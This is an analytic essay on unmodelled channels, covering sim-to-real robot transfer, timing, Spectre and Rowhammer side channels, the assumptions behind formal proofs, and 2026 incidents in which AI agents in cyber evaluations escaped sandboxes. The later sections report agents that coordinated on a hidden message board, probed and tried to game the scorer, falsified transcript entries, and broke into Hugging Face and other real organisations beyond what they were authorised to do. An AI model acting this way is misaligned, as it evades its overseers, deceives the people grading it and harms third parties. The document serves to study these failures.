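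The next test on the real robot varied its starting position, the table's location, the objects and the goals. A policy trained on more simulated data, covering a wider range of situations, succeeded in 69% of attempts, compared with 23% for the policy trained on 100 real demonstrations. This shows the practical advantage of a simulator, which can easily supply varied examples. The comparison doesn't establish that a simulated demonstration is worth more than a real one, because the policy trained in simulation had eight times as many demonstrations.

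Other measurements are much less encouraging. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested vision-language-action models on real robots without any real training data. In one set of results, a model trained on unrandomized simulations succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts in the basic set-up, and randomizing the backgrounds raised this to 6 of 20. When the background, lighting or objects changed, or distracting items were in view, randomization raised the total from 6 of 240 to 24 of 240, which is still only 10%.

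The choice of what to randomize in simulation matters a good deal. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot arm had to put a banana on a plate. The best policy trained in a simulator that varied the background, the lighting and the position and angle of the objects, and it succeeded in 5 of 10 real attempts. A policy trained without the variation in position and angle succeeded in 1 of 10. Varying positions over 20 cm in training worked better than 10 cm, although the real positions covered only 10 cm. A range of 30 cm brought no further gain. With ten attempts per setting, a difference of one success means very little, but the drop from five to one is more substantial.

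Automatic domain randomization starts from measured real values and widens or narrows the range of each simulation parameter according to how well the policy performs at the edges of that range. *Physical AI* points out that it can still adjust only the parameters someone selected.

Training can also include real demonstrations, which carry the effects of everything present when people recorded them, including factors nobody has listed. *Physical AI* describes a method that trains on both real demonstrations and simulated data. The method averaged 83% success across six real tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid, compared with 45% for training on real data alone. Even so, according to the survey, success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee transfer to untested environments.

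A policy trained in simulation can fail on a real robot because the task is hard, rather than because it transferred poorly. In *Zero-HLM*, the humanoid trained on real demonstrations also failed in more than half of its attempts, so task difficulty probably caused most of the failures of the policy trained in simulation.

### What a successful transfer is evidence for

Transfer often works because most of what a simulator omits is small or irrelevant to the task. Jakobi left momentum out of his Khepera simulator because the robot is light enough for its controller to correct the resulting errors as it drives. He did include momentum for the camera robot, which is heavy and takes time to stop. Policies that continually adjust to what they sense can compensate for many small errors, including ones whose causes nobody has identified.

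These successes are evidence, sometimes strong evidence, that a particular policy will still do its task in reality. For example, if Jakobi's maze controller failed more than 5% of the time, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row. That is a good reason to trust the controller in mazes and conditions like those he tested.

A tester might also want to claim that no other controller could make the same robot do something unforeseen. The 60 trials give almost no support for this, because they all tested one controller, and the claim covers every controller the robot could run. The Khepera's proximity sensors emit infrared light and measure its reflection, so a second Khepera nearby could in principle detect the light, and a controller might use this to send a signal. Jakobi's simulator had no second robot, and a controller would have earned nothing for signalling.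 The robot would have turned the right way in all 60 trials whether or not such signalling is possible.

Methods that improve transfer make this kind of discovery less likely during testing. Jakobi's method selects controllers that ignore everything outside the base set, and the transferability approach avoids behaviour that differs on the real robot. Both are sensible ways to get a dependable robot, but they restrict which controllers the search selects, and the physical robot keeps all its other channels. If the robot keeps learning after it leaves the simulator, as Meeden's did, the new search runs on the hardware and can use any of these channels that raises its score.

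## Attacks on computers through timing, power use and disturbed memory

An evolutionary algorithm finds an unmodelled channel by chance, when a random change uses it and raises the score. Human attackers and the AI agents in recent cyber evaluations can study how a machine works and look for channels that its designers left out. Those designers often argue for the system's security using a formal model, a mathematical description of everything the system can do, as well as test results. Attackers have broken such systems without finding any error in the mathematics.

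### Kocher's timing attack

Several widely used encryption systems, including RSA and Diffie-Hellman, rely on the calculation

$$R = y^x \bmod n.$$

Here $x$ is the secret key, $n$ is public, and $y$ is a number that an eavesdropper may see. The notation "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. When the numbers are large enough, nobody knows a practical way to work out $x$ from the others. The formula does not represent how long a computer takes to calculate the output from the inputs.

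Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that the time a computer takes to perform a cryptographic operation can reveal the entire key. This time is a side channel, a physical by-product of computation that reveals information.

A simple program for the calculation starts with a running value of 1 and goes through the key one bit at a time. If the bit is 1, it multiplies the running value by $y$ and then squares the result. If the bit is 0, it only squares the running value. Suppose the key is 1011 in binary (11 in decimal), $y$ is 6, $n$ is 17, and each multiplication or squaring takes 1 microsecond. An arrow in the table marks the step of taking the remainder.

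| Key bit | Multiplication | Squaring | Time (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 6² = 36 → 2 | 2 |
| 0 | skipped | 2² = 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 × 6 = 24 → 7 | 7² = 49 → 15 | 2 |
| 1 | 15 × 6 = 90 → 5 | 5² = 25 → 8 | 2 |

The answer is 5, the value after the last multiplication, and the program discards the final squaring. The whole calculation takes 7 microseconds.

An attacker who knows that the key has four bits and begins with 1 has eight keys to choose from. The four squarings took 4 microseconds, so the remaining time must have gone to three multiplications, which means the key contains three 1s. Only 1011, 1101 and 1110 fit.

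Timing can reveal the order of the bits, although Kocher remarked that intuition might suggest it reveals little more than the number of 1s. Real multiplications take slightly longer for some numbers than for others, and an attacker who knows $y$ can work out which numbers the machine would be multiplying. Kocher introduced the idea with an extreme case. Suppose this machine needs 100 microseconds to multiply 2 by 6. The running value after the first bit is 2. If the second bit were 1, the machine would multiply 2 by 6, and the calculation would take over 100 microseconds. It took 7 microseconds, so the second bit is 0 and the key is 1011.

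Real variations are much smaller. On a 120 MHz PC, Kocher measured an average of about 1,168 microseconds per multiplication, with a standard deviation of 12. The attacker therefore has to time many calculations with different values of $y$ and analyze them statistically. For each guess at the next part of the key, the attacker predicts how long the step that uses it should have taken in each calculation and subtracts the prediction from the total time. A correct guess removes a real source of variation, so the remaining times are less spread out, while a wrong guess adds unrelated variation.

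Suppose the calculation has $w$ steps, each with variance $\mathrm{Var}(t)$, and measurement error is negligible. Correct guesses for the first $b$ steps leave a variance of $(w-b)\,\mathrm{Var}(t)$. If only the first $c$ of those guesses are right, the variance is $(w+b-2c)\,\mathrm{Var}(t)$. For the first of 127 steps, a correct guess therefore leaves $126\,\mathrm{Var}(t)$ and a wrong one leaves $128\,\mathrm{Var}(t)$. With 250 timings, Kocher could still tell the two apart more than 85% of the time. A mistake also shows up later, because every prediction after it fails to match the measurements.

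### Power use and other defences that fell short

One possible repair is to do the multiplication every time and discard the result when the bit is 0, so that all four-bit keys need eight operations. Kocher warned that the total time would still vary, because the time each squaring takes depends on the running value, which depends on the key.

The machine could instead delay every answer until a fixed time. In the toy example, it might finish after 7 microseconds and reply after 8. But its power consumption may change when it finishes, and anyone who can measure the power can recover the time the delay was meant to hide.

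Random delays make the attack slower, but an attacker can compensate by collecting more measurements. The number needed grows roughly with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attacker can break a system with 1,000 timings when they vary by 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay that varies by one second raises the number needed to about 10 million.

Kocher preferred blinding, in which the machine multiplies the input by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects for it afterwards. The time still varies, but the attacker can't predict the variation without knowing which numbers the machine is handling. Even then, the average time reveals roughly how many 1s the key contains, and Kocher noted that blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks.

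### Spectre and the instruction set

Programmers rely on a processor's instruction set, which defines what each instruction does to the stored data. According to Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, this interface between hardware and software has always left out how fast the hardware works. Manufacturers can therefore add features that speed up a processor without changing what any instruction is defined to do.

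Speculative execution is one of these features. A processor often reaches a decision in a program before the data needed to make it has arrived. It predicts the outcome and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work and restores the stored data to its earlier state, so the discarded instructions have no effect on the state defined by the instruction set.

Kocher, Jann Horn and colleagues described a way to exploit processors that run instructions early, based on predictions, in *Spectre Attacks* (2018). In one example, a program holds a public table and a secret, and checks that each request falls inside the table before reading the entry. An attacker sends a request that falls outside the table when the processor predicts that the check will succeed. The processor reads the secret and starts to use it, then undoes the work when the check fails.

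However, it doesn't undo changes to the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The survey *SoK* (2021) explains that the cache's contents can still depend on the secret after the rollback. Data in the cache is faster to read than other data, so the attacker can recover the secret by timing reads.

Kocher and colleagues demonstrated an attacking program that read the entire memory of a victim program they had written for the purpose. The attack also worked from JavaScript, the language of web pages, so it got past the browser's sandbox, which is supposed to keep a page from accessing other data on the computer. *Penetrating Shields* (2023) notes that researchers have since demonstrated many variants.

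A proof based on the instruction set could correctly show that the program in this example never reads outside its table, but the secret would still leak through instructions that the proof's model does not include.

### Rowhammer and disturbed memory

Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Software depends on the data at one address staying unchanged when another address is used, a property that Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) call memory isolation in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*. They found that repeatedly reading one row disturbs the rows physically next to it, and some cells there lose enough charge to change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

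*RowHammer* (2016), a summary of the same work, reports that 110 of the 129 memory modules tested (85%) had these errors, including all the modules from 2012 and 2013. Keeping cells from affecting each other becomes harder as manufacturers pack them closer together. A diagram of the memory's logic shows no way for neighbouring rows to influence each other, just as some cells in Thompson's circuit had no connected path to the output they affected.

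The earliest affected module dated from 2010, four years before the paper. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) learned of the fault from the paper and used it to build two working attacks. One escaped from a sandbox, and the other altered the tables that control which parts of memory each program may use.

Manufacturers responded with a defence called Target Row Refresh. The memory detects rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers learned to bypass it. In September 2025, researchers from ETH Zürich and Google announced Phoenix, an attack on DDR5, a newer type of memory. SecurityWeek reports that they tested it on 15 SK Hynix modules and used it to take full control of an ordinary computer with default settings. The ETH group told The Hacker News, in *Phoenix RowHammer Attack Bypasses Advanced DDR5 Memory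 Protections in 109 Seconds* (2025), that the error correction built into the chips does not stop Rowhammer.

### Graphics memory and neural networks

Neural networks mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own kind of memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer errors on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They spent 30 hours on each of four sections of its memory and found eight bits they could flip.

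They used these flips to damage image-recognition networks whose weights, the numbers a network learns in training, were stored in 16 bits each. Some of these bits form the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the exponent's most significant bit from 0 to 1 usually multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, from 80.26% to 0.02%.

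That figure is the worst of 50 attempts, each with the flip in a different weight. An attacker would usually need fewer, because with one of the flips, eight attempts were enough on average to destroy nearly all the accuracy of the five networks tested. Two of the four flips tested fell on less significant bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attacker also had to share the GPU with the victim, and error correction was off. Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other NVIDIA models, an A100 and an RTX 3080.

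A developer who measures a network's accuracy on test images normally assumes that the weights stay fixed. More test images would give a better estimate of accuracy with those weights, but would not show how easily someone else's program could change them.

NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main defence. It apparently works on blocks of 16 bytes, where it can repair one wrong bit and detect two, which suits rare and scattered faults. The attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) later produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA models with error correction off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. These included 387 cases of two flips in one block and two cases of three flips, which error correction can wrongly treat as a repairable error.

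With error correction on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour. It also let an ordinary user take control of the whole system. The error-correcting code worked as specified, but the attack produced combinations of errors it was not designed to handle.

### What formal proofs prevented

Formal verification is the most thorough way to check a program against a model. Developers specify what the program should do, and a computer checks a proof that the code meets the specification in every case the model allows, which no number of test runs could establish.

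Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research prototypes with such proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems store data on several servers and use a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, to keep the copies consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system.
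- Three were in the tools that carried out the verification.
- Two were in the specifications.

Verdi's shim layer could handle a client's request only if it arrived in one piece, so the server crashed when the network delivered a request in parts. In IronFleet, when the program that checks proofs crashed, another tool misread its output and reported that the code was correct, so any code would have passed.

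Another Verdi bug made a server run out of memory, as the five-in-a-row program did to its opponents. A function generated from verified code listed the requests that a server had missed while it was offline. When there were more than 500,000 of them, the function ran out of stack memory, the working space for unfinished function calls, and crashed the server. The proof did not cover how much stack memory the function would use.

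Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs, but found none. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12. The researchers caution against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems were larger, had many more features and had been in wide use. Even so, protocols like these are notoriously hard to implement, so the absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked. The study did not look for bugs in the operating system or hardware, so it may have missed other false assumptions.

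### The assumptions of the seL4 proof

Sison describes seL4 as the first formally verified operating-system kernel. A kernel is the central part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. The proof shows that seL4's code matches its specification. According to the seL4 project, the proof also rules out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space reserved for its data.

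The project publishes a list of what the proof takes for granted in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main assumptions are:

- About 340 lines of low-level ARM code are correct, and so are about 1,200 lines that start the kernel.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the caches correctly, and they do not affect its behaviour.
- No other device writes directly to memory in a harmful way.
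- The model of the hardware includes every channel through which information could leak.

The project says of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." Only the proof of confidentiality, meaning that secrets do not leak, depends on this assumption. That proof covers the places where the kernel stores data but not differences in timing, so it would not rule out an attack like Spectre.

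Rowhammer violates the hardware assumption that all the proofs rely on. The project's own example of such a failure is a cosmic ray randomly flipping a bit in memory, which is rare enough for most users to accept. An attacker using Rowhammer can cause similar changes deliberately and choose when they happen, which makes the assumption much riskier.

### Adding known channels to the models

Engineers later added many of these channels to their models. In constant-time programming, for example, the programmer makes sure that nothing an attacker can time depends on the secret. To state this formally, let $L(y, k)$ be a record of everything the model lets an attacker observe when the program runs with input $y$ and key $k$. The program is constant-time if

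$$L(y, k) = L(y, k')$$

for every input $y$ and every pair of keys $k$ and $k'$.

Suppose $L$ records only the order of multiplications (M) and squarings (S). The simple program from the toy example fails the test, because the key 1011 produces MSSMSMS while 1110 produces MSMSMSS. The version that always multiplies passes, since every key produces MSMSMSMS. But as Kocher pointed out, that version still leaks, because the individual operations take different times. A proof about all inputs and keys can rule out only leaks that appear in what $L$ records, so detecting this one would require $L$ to include the duration of each operation.

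Spectre exposed another such omission, speculative execution. A program can be constant-time on every path it is supposed to take and still leak a secret on a path that the processor wrongly predicts and begins to execute. *SoK* describes how researchers then extended their formal models to include speculative execution.

The seL4 proof has also improved. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, which translates the source code for the processor, was correct. For some processors, the proof no longer needs that assumption because a tool checks the translated code itself.

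Timing is harder to cover. Sison describes ongoing work to prove that seL4 prevents one program from sending information to another through components they share, such as caches. The kernel can either give each program its own part of a component or clear the component and wait a fixed time before the next program runs. But tests on x86 and Arm processors showed that some shared components could not be cleared, so no kernel could close every timing channel on those processors. The proofs therefore assume a new agreement between hardware and software, in which the processor provides the missing features. An experimental processor developed with ETH Zürich now has them.

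These improvements are valuable because once a model includes a channel, a proof can cover every use of that channel within the model, including ones no attacker has tried. An attacker who can no longer use a buffer overflow may also have to turn to an attack as difficult as Rowhammer.

But the formal models gained speculative execution only after Spectre, and only physical tests of memory modules revealed how common Rowhammer was. The proofs did not lead anyone to these channels. People who understood the hardware could sometimes anticipate such channels. In 1996, Kocher named cache behaviour, power consumption and electromagnetic radiation as possible sources of leaks, and recommended studying "any channel which can carry information from a secure area to the outside". That advice covers leaks like Spectre, but not Rowhammer, which lets an attacker change data inside the secure area.

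## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

A cyber evaluation tests whether an AI agent can attack a computer system. Developers use these evaluations to learn how dangerous a model could be before they release it. They run them in a sandbox, a set of machines meant to isolate the agent from everything else. In 2026, agents in several such evaluations attacked organisations unrelated to the test. OpenAI's agents found ways out of a sandbox that the company thought was closed. Anthropic's agents ran in a set-up left connected to the internet by mistake, while the UK government's testers gave their agents internet access on purpose.

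### The sandbox at OpenAI

The largest incident involved ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program to attack and names the vulnerability it must use. To prove success, the agent submits a "flag", secret data that it should be able to get only by breaking in. OpenAI ran the benchmark with its usual safety filters off to measure the most its models could do.

OpenAI describes the intended environment in its technical report on the incident. Each run had its own container, a walled-off part of a computer with its own files and tools but no direct internet access. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI kept copies of public software packages on an internal server, which ran a product called Artifactory. The testers assumed that this server only supplied packages and that each agent worked alone.

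The real server gave the agents channels to each other and to the outside world that the testers had not modelled. All the agents shared the server, and an agent could leave traces there that others could read. The server could also fetch material from outside, and flaws in its software let agents misuse this ability to reach the internet. OpenAI knew the server was there, unlike Layzell, who had overlooked the PCs near his circuits. It had installed the server as a safety measure, so that agents would not contact public package collections directly.

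### Warning signs from May to July

Agents began misusing the server during training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible training task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it could not open. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a deliberate note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the notes.

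Training reinforced some of this behaviour, much as selection reinforced exploits in the evolutionary searches described earlier. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular "updated" time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a positive reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident.

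OpenAI staff saw some of this activity as it happened. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before the alert, and on 4 July their traffic overloaded it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

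After the overload, OpenAI took the server offline, built a new one, withdrew the shared credentials and blocked the vulnerable paths it knew about. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. The new server came online early on 6 July, and less than two days later agents had reached the internet again.

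### The message board and the attack

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents did next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which the researchers used as their evidence for what the agents believed and wanted.

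OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible, because the program discarded the output of the faulty code that the agent was supposed to exploit. The agent found a way to leave short messages on the new server and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

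Agents with impossible tasks had the most reason to look for another way to succeed. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

One coordinating agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents developed rules for claiming jobs and vetoing plans. After a case of mistaken identity, they also developed rules for signing messages cryptographically. Some agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs but would inform the other agents.

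One series of experiments concerned the scorer, the program that marks each submission. An agent normally learns nothing about the scorer, because it runs only after the agent has submitted its answer and stopped. Several agents therefore left behind small programs that would send a message to the board when the scorer started. One of these revealed the beginning of the command that ran it, which no agent could have learned alone. The evaluation was designed as if a run could find out nothing more once it ended, but the board allowed information to pass from finished runs to those still under way.

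On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The credentials were exposed on the public internet, and the agent posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to return confidential files. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects to join in. By the afternoon, they could run their own commands on one of the servers, and within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. The agents, about 700 in all, downloaded four private code repositories and copied parts of private datasets.

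The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without carrying out the intended attack. They had read the paper that introduced the benchmark and concluded from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's set-up had no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags.

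OpenAI had overlooked some of the environment's channels, and the agents were also wrong about the test because they believed it included a check that did not exist. Much of their work over the following days was aimed at getting around this check. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify their transcripts and interfere with the scoring. These efforts led to the search for Hugging Face credentials. Agents hoped that records of other runs would show how the scorer worked, and a few thought that Hugging Face's machines might host the targets.

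Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have more than one reason:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
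| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis assigned each agent one main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely and warn that the two motives are hard to separate.

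The agents recognized that Hugging Face was outside the exercise. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, but this was rare. Some agents respected certain limits while continuing the attack. For example, one had access to someone's email credentials and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a person, and the first dropped it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

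### Where the published accounts differ

The main disagreement is about motive. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and Fortune (2026) had given a similar account in July. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The table gives some support to both views, since 89 of the 100 agents also showed an interest in solutions or records. But interest in the scorer explains more of what happened, because many of the agents already had the flags and were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Test designers could remove the temptation OpenAI describes by keeping the answers off the internet, but this would do little about agents that want to know how they are being scored.

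The accounts also differ on whether agents falsified records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, where the transcript shows an agent running one command when something else happened. All the examples they found were small, obvious trials of the method. The two statements may refer to different records, but false entries are still a problem for testers, who rely on transcripts to learn what an agent did. More thorough forgeries could have escaped notice, but Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely because they would have expected to find some of intermediate sophistication too.

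OpenAI puts the share of unsolved tasks at 22%, while the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve with the intended vulnerability. These figures could both be right, because a model can get credit for an "impossible" task by obtaining the flag another way if its method isn't checked.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July. The figure of 70,000 counts the messages and files that the agents sent to each other, so the two figures do not conflict. Hugging Face's count begins two days before the first break-in on its own servers because it includes the agents' earlier use of other people's systems as a base.

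OpenAI's description of the main model changed as well. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company calls it an "even more capable" pre-release model. The August report calls it a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Neither investigation was fully independent of what it examined. OpenAI was investigating itself, and it could redact non-public information from the outside researchers' report. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it deliberately deceived them. The broad sequence of events is still well supported, because Hugging Face separately reconstructed the attack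 from its own logs.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but Hugging Face did not know who was running them. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems, where agents had by then gained extensive control. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already revoked two of them because its attacker had used them. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI had a complete record of what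 its agents were doing on the message board, but it connected them to the Hugging Face attack only after an alert about a different attack and a report from the victim.

OpenAI then disabled ExploitGym and removed Artifactory from the environment where its research agents run. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model. It now requires high-risk agents to run inside virtual machines, which imitate whole separate computers, behind two independent layers of network controls. It is also extending automated monitoring of chains of thought to training runs and evaluations. The company says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An alert alone might not have prevented the breach, since the staff who investigated the alert of 27 June let the evaluation continue.

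OpenAI also built a test that measures how often models compromise systems outside their task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product. If this result holds, the July attack is a poor guide to how often customers' agents would behave this way, and a safety result for the product may not apply to the same model in a research environment without these protections.

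### Evaluations connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had reached the internet in or through a test environment belonging to Irregular, a firm that runs evaluations for AI developers. The models had then broken into the systems of three real organisations.

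The test environment in the Anthropic incidents had a working internet connection, although the testers believed that it was isolated and that its targets were fictional. Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner and did not consider the incidents deliberate attempts to escape. Because the connection was already open, a model could reach a real company while doing what looked like the assigned work, whereas agents at OpenAI had to defeat controls to get online.

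State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these incidents to April and reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, so a spot check of a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed them all.

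As in other tests on real equipment, the models could use the channel the testers hadn't accounted for during the test, and the transcripts recorded them using it. But an attack on a real company can look much like an attack on a fictional one, and a tester who believes every target is fictional has no reason to check whether one is real.

The models may all have believed at first that their targets were fictional. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype, and reports that each responded differently to evidence that the targets were real. A model that attacks a company because it thinks the company is fictional is carrying out the test as instructed, and accurate information about its surroundings might be enough to stop it, but such information will not help if the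 model continues after recognising that the target is real. Since the three models reacted differently, a false belief about the targets is unlikely to explain everything they did.

This confusion also limits what a tester can learn from an ordinary cyber evaluation. An attack on a target the agent believes is fictional shows skill, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent would attack the same target if it knew that real people depended on it. The Hugging Face transcripts are stronger evidence of this because the agents identified the company as real and out of scope in their reasoning.

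Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations, notified the organisations and tightened its controls, and it encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

### Tests that included the outside world on purpose

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates advanced models before their public release. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gives the models live internet access and switches off some safety filters during testing. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of these evaluations acted against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation.

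Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of AISI's 122 runs, about 8%. There were 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm. The paper describes the runs as attempts at two challenges, but an AISI blog post quoted by Cyber Daily refers to only one.

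Unlike Anthropic, AISI knew about the internet connection, but it misjudged what the agents would do with it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated and showed signs of possible deception. According to Out-Law, AISI thinks the contributing factors may have included switching off safeguards and not explicitly telling the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Some of the 19 actions may therefore be due as much to vague instructions as to the models. AISI's technical paper calls the targets "in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open whether the agents recognised them as real.

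On 28 July, AISI detected unusual data transfers leaving its systems, three days after the activity began. It started investigating within an hour, then ended the tests and quarantined the environments. OpenAI and Anthropic took much longer to discover their incidents.

In a sealed environment, AISI could have seen at most some failed attempts to connect. It could not have learned which people and organisations the agents would approach, or what they would try to do to them. Testing with internet access revealed this behaviour but exposed outsiders to risk. The 8% figure applies only to these challenges under these permissive conditions. Running the same challenges with clear rules about internet use would show how much of the behaviour remained.

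A full simulation would be a safer way to look for attacks outside an agent's assigned task, but it would have to include targets that the agent was not supposed to attack. If it contained only the assigned target, every model would score zero for such attacks, including any that would attack other targets given the chance.

Simulated targets protect outsiders, but designers still have to decide which ones to include. OpenAI's agents used a package server, a website for sharing datasets, a service that takes screenshots of web pages, and a stranger's rented computer. A simulation built before July would have revealed those routes only if its designers had thought to include them.

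## Why more search inside a model cannot reveal what it omits

If a cyber test simulates only the assigned target, its score for attacks on anyone else will always be zero, no matter how many times it is run or how capable the agent is. A short proof extends this reasoning to any simulator and any search method.

### Two worlds with the same test results

Split the state of the world at time $t$ into the modelled variables $m_t$, which the simulator represents, and the unmodelled variables $u_t$, which are everything else. When a candidate takes action $a_t$, the simulator computes

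$$m_{t+1} = f(m_t, a_t).$$

The candidate's score depends only on the resulting sequence $m_0, m_1, m_2, \dots$ (Any random numbers the simulator uses count as part of $m$.)

Now take two possible worlds, A and B. In both, the modelled variables follow $f$ exactly, so the simulator is right about everything it includes. The unmodelled variables follow a different rule in each world:

$$u_{t+1} = g_A(m_t, u_t, a_t) \quad \text{or} \quad u_{t+1} = g_B(m_t, u_t, a_t).$$

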